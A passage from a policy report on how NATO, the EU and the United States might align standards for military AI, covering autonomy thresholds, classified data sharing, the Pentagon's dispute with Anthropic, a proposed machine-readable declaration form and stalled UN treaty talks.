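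Hegseth is also reorganising the forces that will use these systems. He announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is meant to begin operating on 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs, the officials in charge expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

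Europeans also argue for speed. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, told Euronews (2025) that "if you do not adapt at speed on that scale, then you die." In the same interview, he said he wanted allies to trust the data they use and to work under rules they all understand.

### What worries Europeans

ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian defence institute, argues that the United States "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy. European governments had assumed that American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States, would stay within the shared principles. The brief says Europe cares more about introducing AI safely, transparently and accountably than about speed for its own sake. CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), an overview from a law firm, raises the same concerns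 about human control, legal accountability and democratic oversight.

ICDS's criticism fits the January strategy better than the June memorandum, NSPM-11. The memorandum requires AI to be lawful, reliable and controllable, keeps commanders accountable and orders rigorous testing. These requirements roughly match four of NATO's six principles. The memorandum also gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

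NSPM-11 departs further from the other two principles. It doesn't mention explainability or traceability, and it replaces NATO's commitment to minimise unintended bias with a ban on embedding "ideological bias", which is a different problem. For example, a classifier trained on desert photographs might mistake snow-covered lorries for missile launchers. NATO's principle should cover that bias, which isn't ideological.

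The memorandum also mentions allies in only one provision, which directs the secretary of state to plan how to share American findings about threatening foreign AI. It doesn't mention NATO, and the interoperability it requires is between American agencies. An ally could conclude that Washington is still willing to cooperate but will not wait for a common standard. ICDS itself urges Europeans to deploy military AI faster, so much of the disagreement is about what evidence a system needs before troops receive it.

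### Dependence on American technology

Europeans would be less exposed to a change in American policy if they had other suppliers. Vandier told Politico that Europe has no viable alternative to Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, about six months after defining what it needed.

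The dependence extends to the computers that run such software. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency ordered a cloud from Google that runs on servers with no connection to the company's own network. A year later, EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* reported that NATO leaders had agreed to set up a transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopt advanced AI models. It quotes the agency's head, Dylan Browne, on the need to have such technology ready before a conflict starts.

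Finabel, a body through which European armies study interoperability, judges dependence in its report *European Defence AI* by who controls access, who can maintain and adapt the system, and whether a credible alternative exists. Google cannot simply disconnect an isolated cloud, so NATO has good control over access, but NATO still needs Google's updates. Maven does badly on alternatives if Vandier is right. A European army can run an open-weight model from the French company Mistral on its own computers, so it controls access, but it still has to build the tools that turn a language model into something a targeting officer can use.

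ICDS wants European allies to be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without American help. France has started on a smaller scale, with a plan for a NATO centre of excellence on AI in Rennes. La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) reports that Britain, Germany and Italy support the plan, and that the centre is due to open in 2027 despite early American resistance. Such centres train people and develop concepts, so this one could spread European expertise, but it won't replace Maven.

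The worry about access has a precedent. In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and the satellite company Maxar suspended Ukrainian users' access to an American government imagery service, even though the equipment still worked.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over permitted uses can cut off supply even between an American company and its own government. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February and March 2026, it took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against the company, including designating it a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence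 work.

Anthropic maintained that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The government argued that a company able to influence a model that soldiers depend on is a security risk. A federal appeals court accepted the government's argument and upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

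NSPM-11 applied the Pentagon's position much more widely. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This covers subcontractors too, and exceptions can last at most a year.

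An allied headquarters could lose a model through such a dispute without being involved in it. Suppose the Dutch army uses a planning tool from an American contractor, and the tool runs on a model that Washington has just banned from defence work. The contractor may decide to maintain only one version of the tool and replace the model for every customer. Dutch officers would then have the same program running on a different model, and would have to repeat their tests before relying on it.

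Competition between suppliers offers the Dutch limited protection. In 2025 the Pentagon also signed AI contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, so losing one company did not leave it without models. For the Dutch, however, all four suppliers are subject to the same foreign government. The memorandum's reasoning applies to them at least as strongly. If the United States cannot accept that an American company might switch off its systems, a European minister has good reason to worry about a foreign company that must obey a foreign government.

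The quarrel also affects European buyers. A country that wanted Anthropic's limits could still write them into its own contract, because "any lawful use" applies only to suppliers' dealings with the Pentagon. But companies would have to weigh a small European order against their relations with a much larger American customer.

### Why allies cannot share what they know

American and European officers agree more readily about the obstacles to sharing data. When British and French soldiers exercised in Estonia in May 2026, their phones showed only their own country's forces, and they couldn't see data from an Estonian radar, according to the Associated Press report in AsiaOne's *For NATO's new data sharing system the biggest hurdle is politics* (2026). Major Schiff, the US Army officer working on the eastern flank's data network, described another exercise where American and Italian troops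 had the same phones and software but couldn't exchange data. The American soldiers photographed their screens and sent the pictures to a group chat.

US Army engineers in Germany have built a system called the Data Backbone to connect such networks and have tested it in controlled settings in Romania and Britain. The software is open source, although the US Army currently maintains it. Each country decides which data to share. Colonel Teddy Kleisner, who oversees technology integration for the US Army in Europe and Africa, said that every NATO country had agreed to back the system. He believes that the technology works and that the harder problems are now "bureaucratic".

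Security classification limits what allies can share. A country that receives classified information generally needs the originator's consent before passing it on, and this rule becomes more restrictive as software combines more sources. Suppose a threat map uses data from five countries, and there is an 80 per cent chance that each would release its part to a given ally. If they decide independently, the chance that the ally may see the whole map is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Adding a sixth source would improve the map but reduce that chance to about 26 per cent.

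If five countries' secret images are used to train one AI model, none of them can later remove its images from the weights. A country that withdraws consent would have to trust its allies to retrain the model or stop using it. Allies that never saw the images might also learn something about them by querying the model.

In November 2026, Vandier told the publication Rapporteur that these outdated security rules limit allies' ability to share classified information and so hinder NATO's use of AI, according to Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026). He also thought that AI could help different countries' military systems work together. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in NATO's troubles, and its account is second-hand, but the complaint matches what other NATO officials have said on the record.

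Major General Lynch, the NATO intelligence official, made a similar point in May about data from commercial satellites, which should be easier to share than secrets. Wentling (2026) reports in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* that the 32 members share such data through exceptions and workarounds. Lynch asked for new policies on data use, classification guides, model contracts and rules on what countries may release, according to Developments Today's *NATO sees governance, not data supply, as the bottleneck*.

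Ukraine declassified information about Russian positions so that troops at every level could see it on a shared digital map called DELTA. When more Russian missiles than usual began getting through, engineers used DELTA's data to discover in less than an hour that the missiles were diving from a different altitude, and Ukraine then moved its air defences.

NATO could likewise share a Russian drone's location without revealing how an ally detected it, though the location alone can sometimes give the method away. If Russia learns that NATO tracked a drone flying low behind a hill, it can infer that the sensor was overhead. Delaying the track by two hours would protect the sensor, but a Geran ten minutes from its target would arrive long before the track was shared. NATO would also have to persuade several governments, while Ukraine had to persuade only one.

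The Pentagon is trying to speed up such decisions with a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, quotes a memo that blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction" and calls them a danger to the department's mission. Software might tell an American officer within seconds that a radar track is safe to release, but releasing a French track would still require France's consent.

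### Where the agreements leave gaps

Set against the four things that allies could standardise, the existing agreements are most complete for data formats and thinnest for decisions about force.

| What to standardise | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data formats | STANAGs, the US-UK declaration, the Data Backbone | Permission to share the data |
| Testing and assurance | NATO's principles, national certification, the European Defence Agency's recommendations | A common pass mark and acceptance of one another's tests |
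| Authority thresholds | National rules and the Baltic procedure for pilots | A shared rule for when software may fire |
| Response triggers | The Baltic procedure for drones | Public evidence of triggers for larger or cross-border attacks |

The gap in testing may be the easiest to narrow. The United States has ordered its own standard testing methods, and the European Defence Agency has proposed a European framework, so NATO could compare the two before incompatible systems are established. However, NSPM-11 allows the United States to classify its methods, which could prevent allies from making that comparison.

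The obstacle to agreeing on authority thresholds is political. The European Defence Fund's condition comes closest to a written limit on autonomous attacks, but it restricts spending and doesn't affect weapons already in service. The American directive covers American weapons wherever they are, and its text may change.

Finabel's *One more challenge to EU unity?* points out that decision-support systems often use fixed rules to rank threats, and that current interoperability agreements don't make those rules match. Suppose two drones approach a town that has one interceptor. The first will hit an empty warehouse in two minutes, and the second will hit a hospital in four. Software that ranks threats by arrival time will recommend stopping the first, while software that ranks them by expected harm will recommend stopping the second. If they followed these recommendations, two allied officers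 would target different drones, even if both programs used the same map, passed every test and required human approval to fire.

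## How could NATO, the EU and the United States reach agreement?

Nobody has the authority to make the two officers' governments rank threats the same way. NATO, the EU and the United States each control part of what an agreement would need, but their talks usually involve only two of the three.

### Which channels still work

NATO's committees have the most authority. The North Atlantic Council can adopt a policy by consensus, and the Committee for Standardization oversees the standardization agreements (STANAGs) that members ratify. The United States sits on both committees, but the EU is not a member of either.

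EU and NATO staff cooperate under three joint declarations, the latest from January 2023. They hold seven "Structured Dialogues", according to NATO's *Eleventh progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2026), which covers the year to May 2026. One deals with emerging technologies, including AI, and the staffs held further talks on AI alone. The previous year, the dialogue on emerging technologies paid particular attention to AI with both civilian and military uses, according to CDE Almería's *Tenth EU-NATO report highlights joint efforts to strengthen cooperation*.

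NATO and EU staff have also given more than 340 briefings to each other's committees since July 2016, or nearly three a month. EUISS (2026), the EU's security research institute, sees value in the exchange itself because it makes each side aware of the other's plans and concerns. The military staffs have a joint work plan, which their directors reviewed on 22 June 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU and NATO deepen military cooperation with new focus on Ukraine aid*, 2026), but neither the staff nor their directors can commit a government to anything.

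The most useful thing NATO and the EU have produced together on autonomy so far is a shared set of terms for autonomous systems. Staff from NATO and the European Defence Agency worked it out, and it became STANREC 4887, a non-binding recommendation for all 36 countries in NATO, the EU or both. These include Turkey and Cyprus, whose dispute has blocked much other cooperation. The same staff work led NATO to adapt STANAG 4670 to the Agency's framework for drone operations. EU and NATO experts can evidently align technical texts, but shared terms don't settle who may approve the use of a weapon.

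Only one standing forum brings the governments of all three parties together: the occasional joint meetings of NATO's North Atlantic Council and the EU's Political and Security Committee, which is made up of ambassadors from the EU's member states. NATO lists three such meetings in the year to May 2026. The formal one concerned Operation Althea, the EU's military mission in Bosnia, and the two informal ones concerned moving troops across Europe and supporting Ukraine. None was about AI. The meetings are for consultation, so they would not produce a standard.

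Washington and Brussels used to have their own forum, the Trade and Technology Council, which brought together European commissioners and American cabinet secretaries twice a year from 2021. Wójtowicz (2025), in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, judges its successes limited. Its sixth meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, announced new partnerships on AI and 6G networks, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's what to know about the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2024). The European Commission's *Welcome to the Trade and Technology Council Community* now describes the cooperation as "no longer active" and says its online community will close on 30 September 2026. Congress had no formal role in approving the council's results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), so the council depended on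 both executives being willing to meet.

Governments are more active in making bilateral agreements. *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, a German Marshall Fund proposal (Kliman, 2026), reports that the United States has recently signed "technology prosperity deals" with several European countries, some of which cover defence technology. Two governments can agree faster than 32. But if the United States signed a separate deal with each of the other 31 allies, those deals would cover only 31 of the 496 possible pairs. Unless every deal used the same text, there would still be no agreement covering the use of a German radar with a Polish battery.

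| Channel | Who takes part | What it can decide | State in late 2026 | Results on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Council and committees | 32 allies | Policy, and standards for members to ratify | Active | Six principles, an AI strategy |
| Council with the EU's Political and Security Committee | NATO and EU governments | Nothing binding | Active | No meeting on AI in the year to May 2026 |
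| EU-NATO staff talks | Officials and officers | Nothing binding | Active | Exchanges on AI; shared terms for autonomous systems |
| Trade and Technology Council | European Commission, US cabinet | Joint statements and plans | Inactive | None; its AI work was civilian |
| Bilateral deals | United States and one ally | What the two governments promise | Active | Some defence technology; counter-drone data with Britain |

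### What two parliaments asked for

The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* warned that AI without proper oversight in command centres or missile launch facilities "could escalate an automated reciprocal conflict", which is close to Scharre's idea of a flash war. Parliament adopted the report as a resolution in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

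The report described the Trade and Technology Council as a potential forum for setting global rules for AI. It suggested giving the council a parliamentary side, with members of Congress and the European Parliament. It also suggested a transatlantic working group in which governments, standards bodies, companies and civil society would draft common standards and ethical guidelines.

That plan was not suited to the danger. The council dealt with trade and technology, and the same report called for a strict separation between civilian AI and purely military AI. It referred to a United Nations expert group for lethal autonomous weapons, and recommended closer cooperation with NATO specifically on cyber defence. Software that advises a general to raise a missile battery's alert level is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, a cyber tool or a civilian product. The report also called for an international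 framework for AI-assisted weapons, but it did not name a transatlantic body to negotiate one.

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly is a body of legislators from member countries that is separate from NATO and can only make recommendations. It addressed military AI in Resolution 495 of November 2024, published in *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2024* (2024). The resolution calls for a structured dialogue between NATO and the EU to keep their main AI documents aligned, particularly on ethics. It also urges governments to keep developing and enforcing joint operational standards, and to consider how smaller allies could contribute to them.

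Some of this has happened, though not necessarily because of the resolution. The dialogue on emerging technologies was under way by May 2025, according to NATO (2025). The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* notes that the European Defence Agency's white paper refers to NATO's six principles. The EU's texts and NATO's have never differed much. Both differ more from the Pentagon's newer policy, and talks between EU and NATO officials cannot resolve that difference because neither group represents the Pentagon.

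The European Parliament's *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (January 2026) asks EU governments to work with NATO to review their rules of engagement, which help determine who may fire, so that they can respond to new kinds of threat. NATO changed its Baltic procedure six months later, but the Parliament had no vote on that decision.

### The proposals from 2026

*AI and Allied Defence*, which the GLOBSEC US Foundation published on 25 June 2026, is mainly about NATO and the EU diverging. NATO wants allied forces to work together, while the EU wants control over critical technology and a stronger European industry. The foundation considers "unmanaged decoupling" a greater risk than the difference in approach. For example, the EU might pay for a drone network that passes every European test but cannot exchange data with NATO's.

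GLOBSEC proposes a common baseline, called "responsibility by design", that would leave each organisation's mandate intact. The term usually means that developers build accountability into a system from the start. The baseline could help if it specified, for example, which decisions a system must log. If it were as general as NATO's six principles, governments could again accept it while keeping incompatible rules. GLOBSEC expects decisions over the next two to three years to determine whether NATO and the EU end up with compatible systems.

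Because the United States and Europe disagree, Kliman proposes that they divide military AI into separate uses and first set standards for those least directly involved in strikes, such as logistics, cyber defence and the processing of surveillance data. He argues that they would gain a good deal of interoperability even if they never agreed on autonomous targeting.

This negotiating order is sensible, but surveillance data can lead directly to a strike. In the example of the Russian patrol aircraft, Ally A contributed only a radar track with a probability attached, and that track started the engagement. A standard for surveillance data would therefore have to cover what a receiving country may do with the data, which would reopen the argument over targeting.

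Kliman offers a more useful way to think about sovereignty. He divides it into political, industrial, data, operational and procurement sovereignty, and advises governments to decide which kinds they must protect fully and which they can share. For example, a Dutch minister could accept American software and share Dutch radar data but keep control over when a Dutch battery fires.

Companies would also gain from a common standard because American and European firms already sell to governments across the Atlantic. Kliman counts six contracts between the five leading American defence start-ups and European governments, and eight between the five leading European start-ups and the US government. American investors provided more than a third of the nearly $9 billion invested in European defence technology companies in 2025.

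CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, is the least ambitious of the three. It describes a grand transatlantic agreement on AI as unfeasible for now and suggests joint scenario planning and regular policy talks so that neither side surprises the other. Scenario planning could be more useful than it sounds, because officials who worked through the patrol aircraft case together would have to say which country's rule applied, a question they can avoid in general statements of principle.

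| Proposal | Members | Agenda | Output | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2022 | EU and US, with companies and civil society | AI standards and ethics | Common standards and guidelines | None |
| NATO Parliamentary Assembly, 2024 | NATO and EU | Main AI documents, especially on ethics | Aligned documents | None; it urges governments to enforce standards |
| GLOBSEC, 2026 | NATO and EU | Governance, data, testing, capabilities | A common baseline | None in its summary |
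| Kliman, 2026 | US and Europe, with Indo-Pacific partners where useful | Less disputed military uses first | Standards for each use | None |
| CERRE, 2026 | EU and US | Policy differences, security risks | Fewer surprises, shared risk assessments | None |

### What stands in the way

The EU has limited powers to bargain with. The European Student Think Tank's *Blind spots in AI governance* (2025) explains that a common EU defence would need a unanimous decision by the European Council and then ratification by every member state under its own constitution. The Commission can discuss research money or civilian product rules with the United States, but it cannot promise that a Polish operator will approve each shot. Poland can make that promise in NATO, which also includes 22 other EU countries.

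A dispute over Cyprus limits what NATO and the EU can share. Turkey, a NATO member, does not recognise the government of Cyprus, an EU member that has no security agreement with NATO. *Between the Berlaymont and the Glass Palace* (Ellison and Fiott, 2026), a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, concludes that the conflict between Cyprus, Turkey and Greece in effect stifles information-sharing and lets single states veto cooperation. If NATO's experts compiled a secret table of how often each ally's software mistakes light aircraft for drones, they could not simply send it to a committee of all 27 EU members, even though 23 of those governments are entitled to see it because they belong to NATO.

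Some governments get round this by having one military representative sit on both organisations' military committees. Ellison and Fiott point out that France, Germany and the Netherlands each do so. A German general therefore knows what both organisations are planning without either sending the other a document. This helps Germany keep its policy consistent, but it gives Cyprus and Turkey no new way to exchange anything.

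Nine NATO allies are outside the EU: the United States, Canada, Britain, Norway, Iceland, Turkey, Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia. An EU standard would not bind, for example, the Turkish pilots who took over the Baltic patrol at Ämari in July. Washington has worried about exclusion from European defence projects since at least 1998, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright warned Europeans against duplicating NATO, discriminating against allies outside the EU and decoupling from the United States. The EU has since admitted American, Canadian, Norwegian and British partners to some of its joint defence projects.

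Distrust between Washington and European capitals has grown since those arrangements began. The European Parliament's January resolution describes the US National Security Strategy of December 2025 as a radical shift that announces "actions akin to foreign interference". The resolution also calls the Trump administration's ambition to annex Greenland a fundamental threat to the transatlantic alliance. According to Ellison and Fiott, the administration regards the EU as the wrong kind of security organisation because its members pool sovereignty and it does not respond well enough to American demands.

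Transatlantic tension has already affected talks on military AI. At a summit in A Coruña in February 2026, about a third of the countries present signed a declaration on governing AI in warfare, and the United States declined. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that the tension made some other countries hesitate to sign. According to Kliman, Washington has also moved away from a blueprint that 60 countries endorsed in 2024.

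Ellison and Fiott expect EU-NATO cooperation to continue mostly among staff, since NATO's leaders have little reason to advertise it to an American administration sceptical of the EU. Quiet staff talks are less likely to provoke a veto from Washington, but staff cannot settle political questions. Ellison and Fiott recommend closer ties between the North Atlantic Council and the EU's Political and Security Committee. They doubt that a more European NATO would remove every obstacle, because replacing NATO's American commander with a European would not resolve the Cyprus dispute.

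### From expert talks to a working standard

Oktenli proposes that each country declare its authority threshold in machine-readable form. This is a good candidate for a first agreement because governments would only have to state their rules, not change them. They would need to agree on the form of the declaration, and a simple version might look like this:

| Field | Example of an entry | When it changes |
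|---|---|---|
| Who approves a shot | An operator, each time | When the government changes its policy |
| Permitted targets | Uncrewed aircraft only | When the government changes its policy |
| Evidence needed | Radar and camera | When sensors or threats change |
| Area | National airspace, at least 5 km from the border | In a crisis, perhaps daily |
| Software version tested | Classifier 4.2 | At every update |
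| Expiry date | 30 June | At every renewal |

Experts would first have to define the entries, including whether "an operator approves" covers an operator who fails to object for ten seconds. They could start with the terms in STANREC 4887, and the European Defence Agency already discusses the ethical use of AI with NATO's Science and Technology Organization.

The blank form could be unclassified even if every completed one is secret. All 36 countries could then help write the form, as they did with the vocabulary, and Cyprus could comment on the wording without seeing any of Turkey's answers. The completed forms would go only to allies with forces in the same network.

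The next step is to set up a NATO working group to turn the form into a draft STANAG. A small ally such as Estonia, whose airspace other countries' jets defend, could propose the group. That would also answer the Parliamentary Assembly's call for smaller allies to contribute.

National replies could take longer than the drafting. Suppose each of the 32 governments independently takes between three and 24 months to ratify, with every length in that range equally likely. On average, the twelfth ratification would arrive after about 11 months and the last after about 23. A committee that required only twelve ratifications for promulgation would therefore finish about a year sooner than one that waited for all 32. Until a country declared its rule, the network could assume that a person there must approve every shot, so a late reply would slow that country's batteries but would not let their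 software fire without approval.

Ratification doesn't put the form into anyone's software. The proposals lack enforcement, which the EU and the United States could supply. NATO reports that the European Defence Fund's calls for proposals already refer to unclassified STANAGs where they apply. If the Fund made the form a condition of funding, European companies that wanted its money would have to build the form into their software. The American task force that runs the counter-drone marketplace could require the same of its sellers. Neither step needs a treaty between the EU and the United States.

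An exercise would then show whether the form works. The Portuguese Navy, NATO and the European Defence Agency already organise REPMUS, the world's largest event for testing unmanned maritime systems. Three countries could bring batteries or vessels with different declared rules, receive the same simulated track, and check whether the shared system applied the strictest rule and logged it. They should also cut the data link halfway through to see how a battery that cannot receive its neighbours' declarations responds to a drone.

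NATO and the EU have also extended their programme of parallel crisis exercises to 2026 and 2027. These exercises would suit the other half of the test, in which ministers have to change a declaration at short notice and find out how long the change takes to reach a battery.

### How long the route would take

NATO's progress report does not say how long STANREC 4887 or the revised STANAG 4670 took to write, but three related cases give some idea.

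NATO leaders agreed in 1999 that the EU should be able to carry out basic military tasks alone. The two organisations concluded the necessary arrangements, known as Berlin Plus, in 2003. Their best-known use came in 2004, five years after the political decision, when the EU took over NATO's mission in Bosnia. NATO gave itself about 14 months to produce an AI certification standard, but seven months after the deadline its revised AI strategy included no mention of a finished standard. By contrast, about two months after a NATO jet first shot down a drone in the Baltics, the alliance agreed to turn its patrols there into an air defence mission.

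The Baltic decision was fast partly because it gave new orders to forces that already had aircraft, and nobody had to ratify a document or rewrite software. A declaration format needs both steps, so the other two cases are better guides. The times below are estimates and do not come from records of past STANAGs.

| Stage | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on terms and fields | 6 months | 12 months |
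| Working group drafts the STANAG | 6 months | 18 months |
| Governments reply and NATO promulgates it | 11 months | 23 months |
| Countries and suppliers change their software | 6 months | 24 months |
| Exercise and corrections | 3 months | 12 months |
| Total | 32 months | 89 months |

If work began in January 2027, the fast route would end in September 2029, just after GLOBSEC's window of two to three years. A weapon that changed as often as Russia's V2U, about every four months, could change eight times before the fast route ended and 22 times before the slow one did.

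A standard can govern software that changes quickly even if the standard itself is slow to change, because it would fix only the fields, and a government could update its own entries in an afternoon.

Testing would be the harder part to speed up. If a supplier updates a classifier every four months and an ally needs three months to retest it, the ally has valid results for the current version for only one month out of every four. Cutting the retest to two weeks would raise that to three and a half months. Until it finishes the retest, the ally could run the old version or change its declaration to require an operator to approve every shot.

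Allies could also hold the trial before they write the STANAG. The North Atlantic Council could ask every country that sends forces to the Baltic mission to fill in a trial version of the form. A handful of countries could do this within a year, and the working group could then draft from a form that officers had already used. Any ally could block the request, and the first users would have more influence over the final text than those who came later. But Washington and European capitals would not have to settle their argument about human control to run the trial. An American battery could declare that its software may fire inside a set area, and a Dutch radar unit could declare that a person must approve any shot based on its tracks. The officer running the network would see from the forms that the two rules conflict before a drone arrived.

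## Can standards work if adversaries do not accept them?

Russia and China have accepted none of these standards, but many of the benefits don't depend on their agreement. An American battery and a Dutch radar unit, for example, can declare their rules to each other without it. Better testing, training and settings might have saved the two allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003, regardless of what Iraq did. Common rules can also stop an allied battery from firing without the approval its government requires.

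Other benefits need the adversary's cooperation. A NATO country can keep its own interceptors on its side of the border, but it can't make Russia do the same. If the NATO country takes its batteries out of automatic mode to show that it wants calm, that works only if Russia notices the change and understands it. Often only Russia knows that one of its drones has gone off course.

Suppose, with invented figures, that NATO and Russia each have a 10 per cent chance of firing by mistake during a crisis. The chance that at least one of them does so is 19 per cent. Allied standards that halved NATO's risk would cut the overall chance to 14.5 per cent. If Russia halved its risk too, the overall chance would fall to just under 10 per cent, so the allies can achieve about half of that reduction alone.

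### Who has joined the wider efforts

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final version that November. Nearly 60 countries, including most of NATO as well as Japan and South Korea, had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration, which isn't legally binding, calls for legal reviews, testing, training against automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2024, working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight began discussing how to put these measures into practice. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version left that out.

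A separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain began in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both endorsed that summit's short call to action, but the hosts did not invite Russia. In Seoul in 2024, the United States backed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña in 2026, neither country signed the summit's declaration.

China has been more willing to make a narrow promise about nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader could keep control of that decision and still rely on a false warning produced by software.

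| Effort | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Had not endorsed it by late 2024 | Had not endorsed it by late 2024 |
| The Hague summit, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | Declined | Declined | Did not sign |
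| Binding UN treaty, November 2026 | Opposed | Reportedly willing | Opposed |

### The Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. At its review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Belgium, Austria and Brazil, sought negotiations on a binding treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members could block the talks.

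*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker on the last night. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the account is specific about the wording. At about two in the morning, the draft still asked states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The head of Russia's delegation had reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

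A group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably. NATO planners therefore can't count on any legal limit on Russian autonomous weapons before 2029, and perhaps not then.

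The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberately stalling, while American delegates looked for a compromise. It also lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Belgium helped lead the campaign for a treaty, so NATO members had no common position.

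According to the same summary, China said it supported or was open to a new protocol. That may commit it to little, because its 2018 paper for the UN talks defined autonomous weapons very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn to expand its own abilities. Russia's V2U may choose its own targets, but nobody has shown that it teaches itself new functions, so it would probably fall outside this definition.

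### Where the three governments stand now

Washington has become less willing to sign multilateral texts on military AI but still negotiates with Beijing. During Xi's visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. China Military Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) separately lists a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The White House wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) doesn't define an AI incident. If an American drone strayed towards a Chinese ship because of a software fault, officials might first have to work out which channel to use.

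The military memorandum was still under negotiation on 15 November. The Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, attributed the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration. But the American and Chinese militaries' working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

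After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weak requirement, since a commander who switches on a battery in the morning is involved in every shot it fires that day. Bessent also referred once to "any military decisions" and another time only to major actions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

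Russia has accepted the least. In Geneva, it argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. It hasn't joined the United States and China in their statements on human control. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reached some agreement on nuclear risks when they met in November, according to Global News' *Trump, Xi and Putin reach agreements on oil and nuclear risks*. But their short statement did not mention the war in Ukraine, where Russia uses most of its AI-enabled weapons.

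### Why inspectors can't count autonomy

Nuclear arms control relied on objects that are hard to hide and slow to build. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. After an inspector counted the missiles at a base, the country that owned them couldn't quickly build more.

A drone's owner can change its software in minutes. A treaty might ban software for choosing human targets. If Russia had 1,000 drones and secretly installed the banned software on 50 of them, inspectors who examined 30 at random would have about a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But if Russia removed the software before the visit and reinstalled it afterwards, inspectors would find nothing, even if they examined all 1,000.

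Inspecting the hardware doesn't show whether a drone is autonomous, because the same parts, such as the computers found in Russian wreckage, can serve a drone with or without autonomy. A treaty could ban powerful onboard computers, but then NATO's interceptors would lose the software that guides them in the last half-second.

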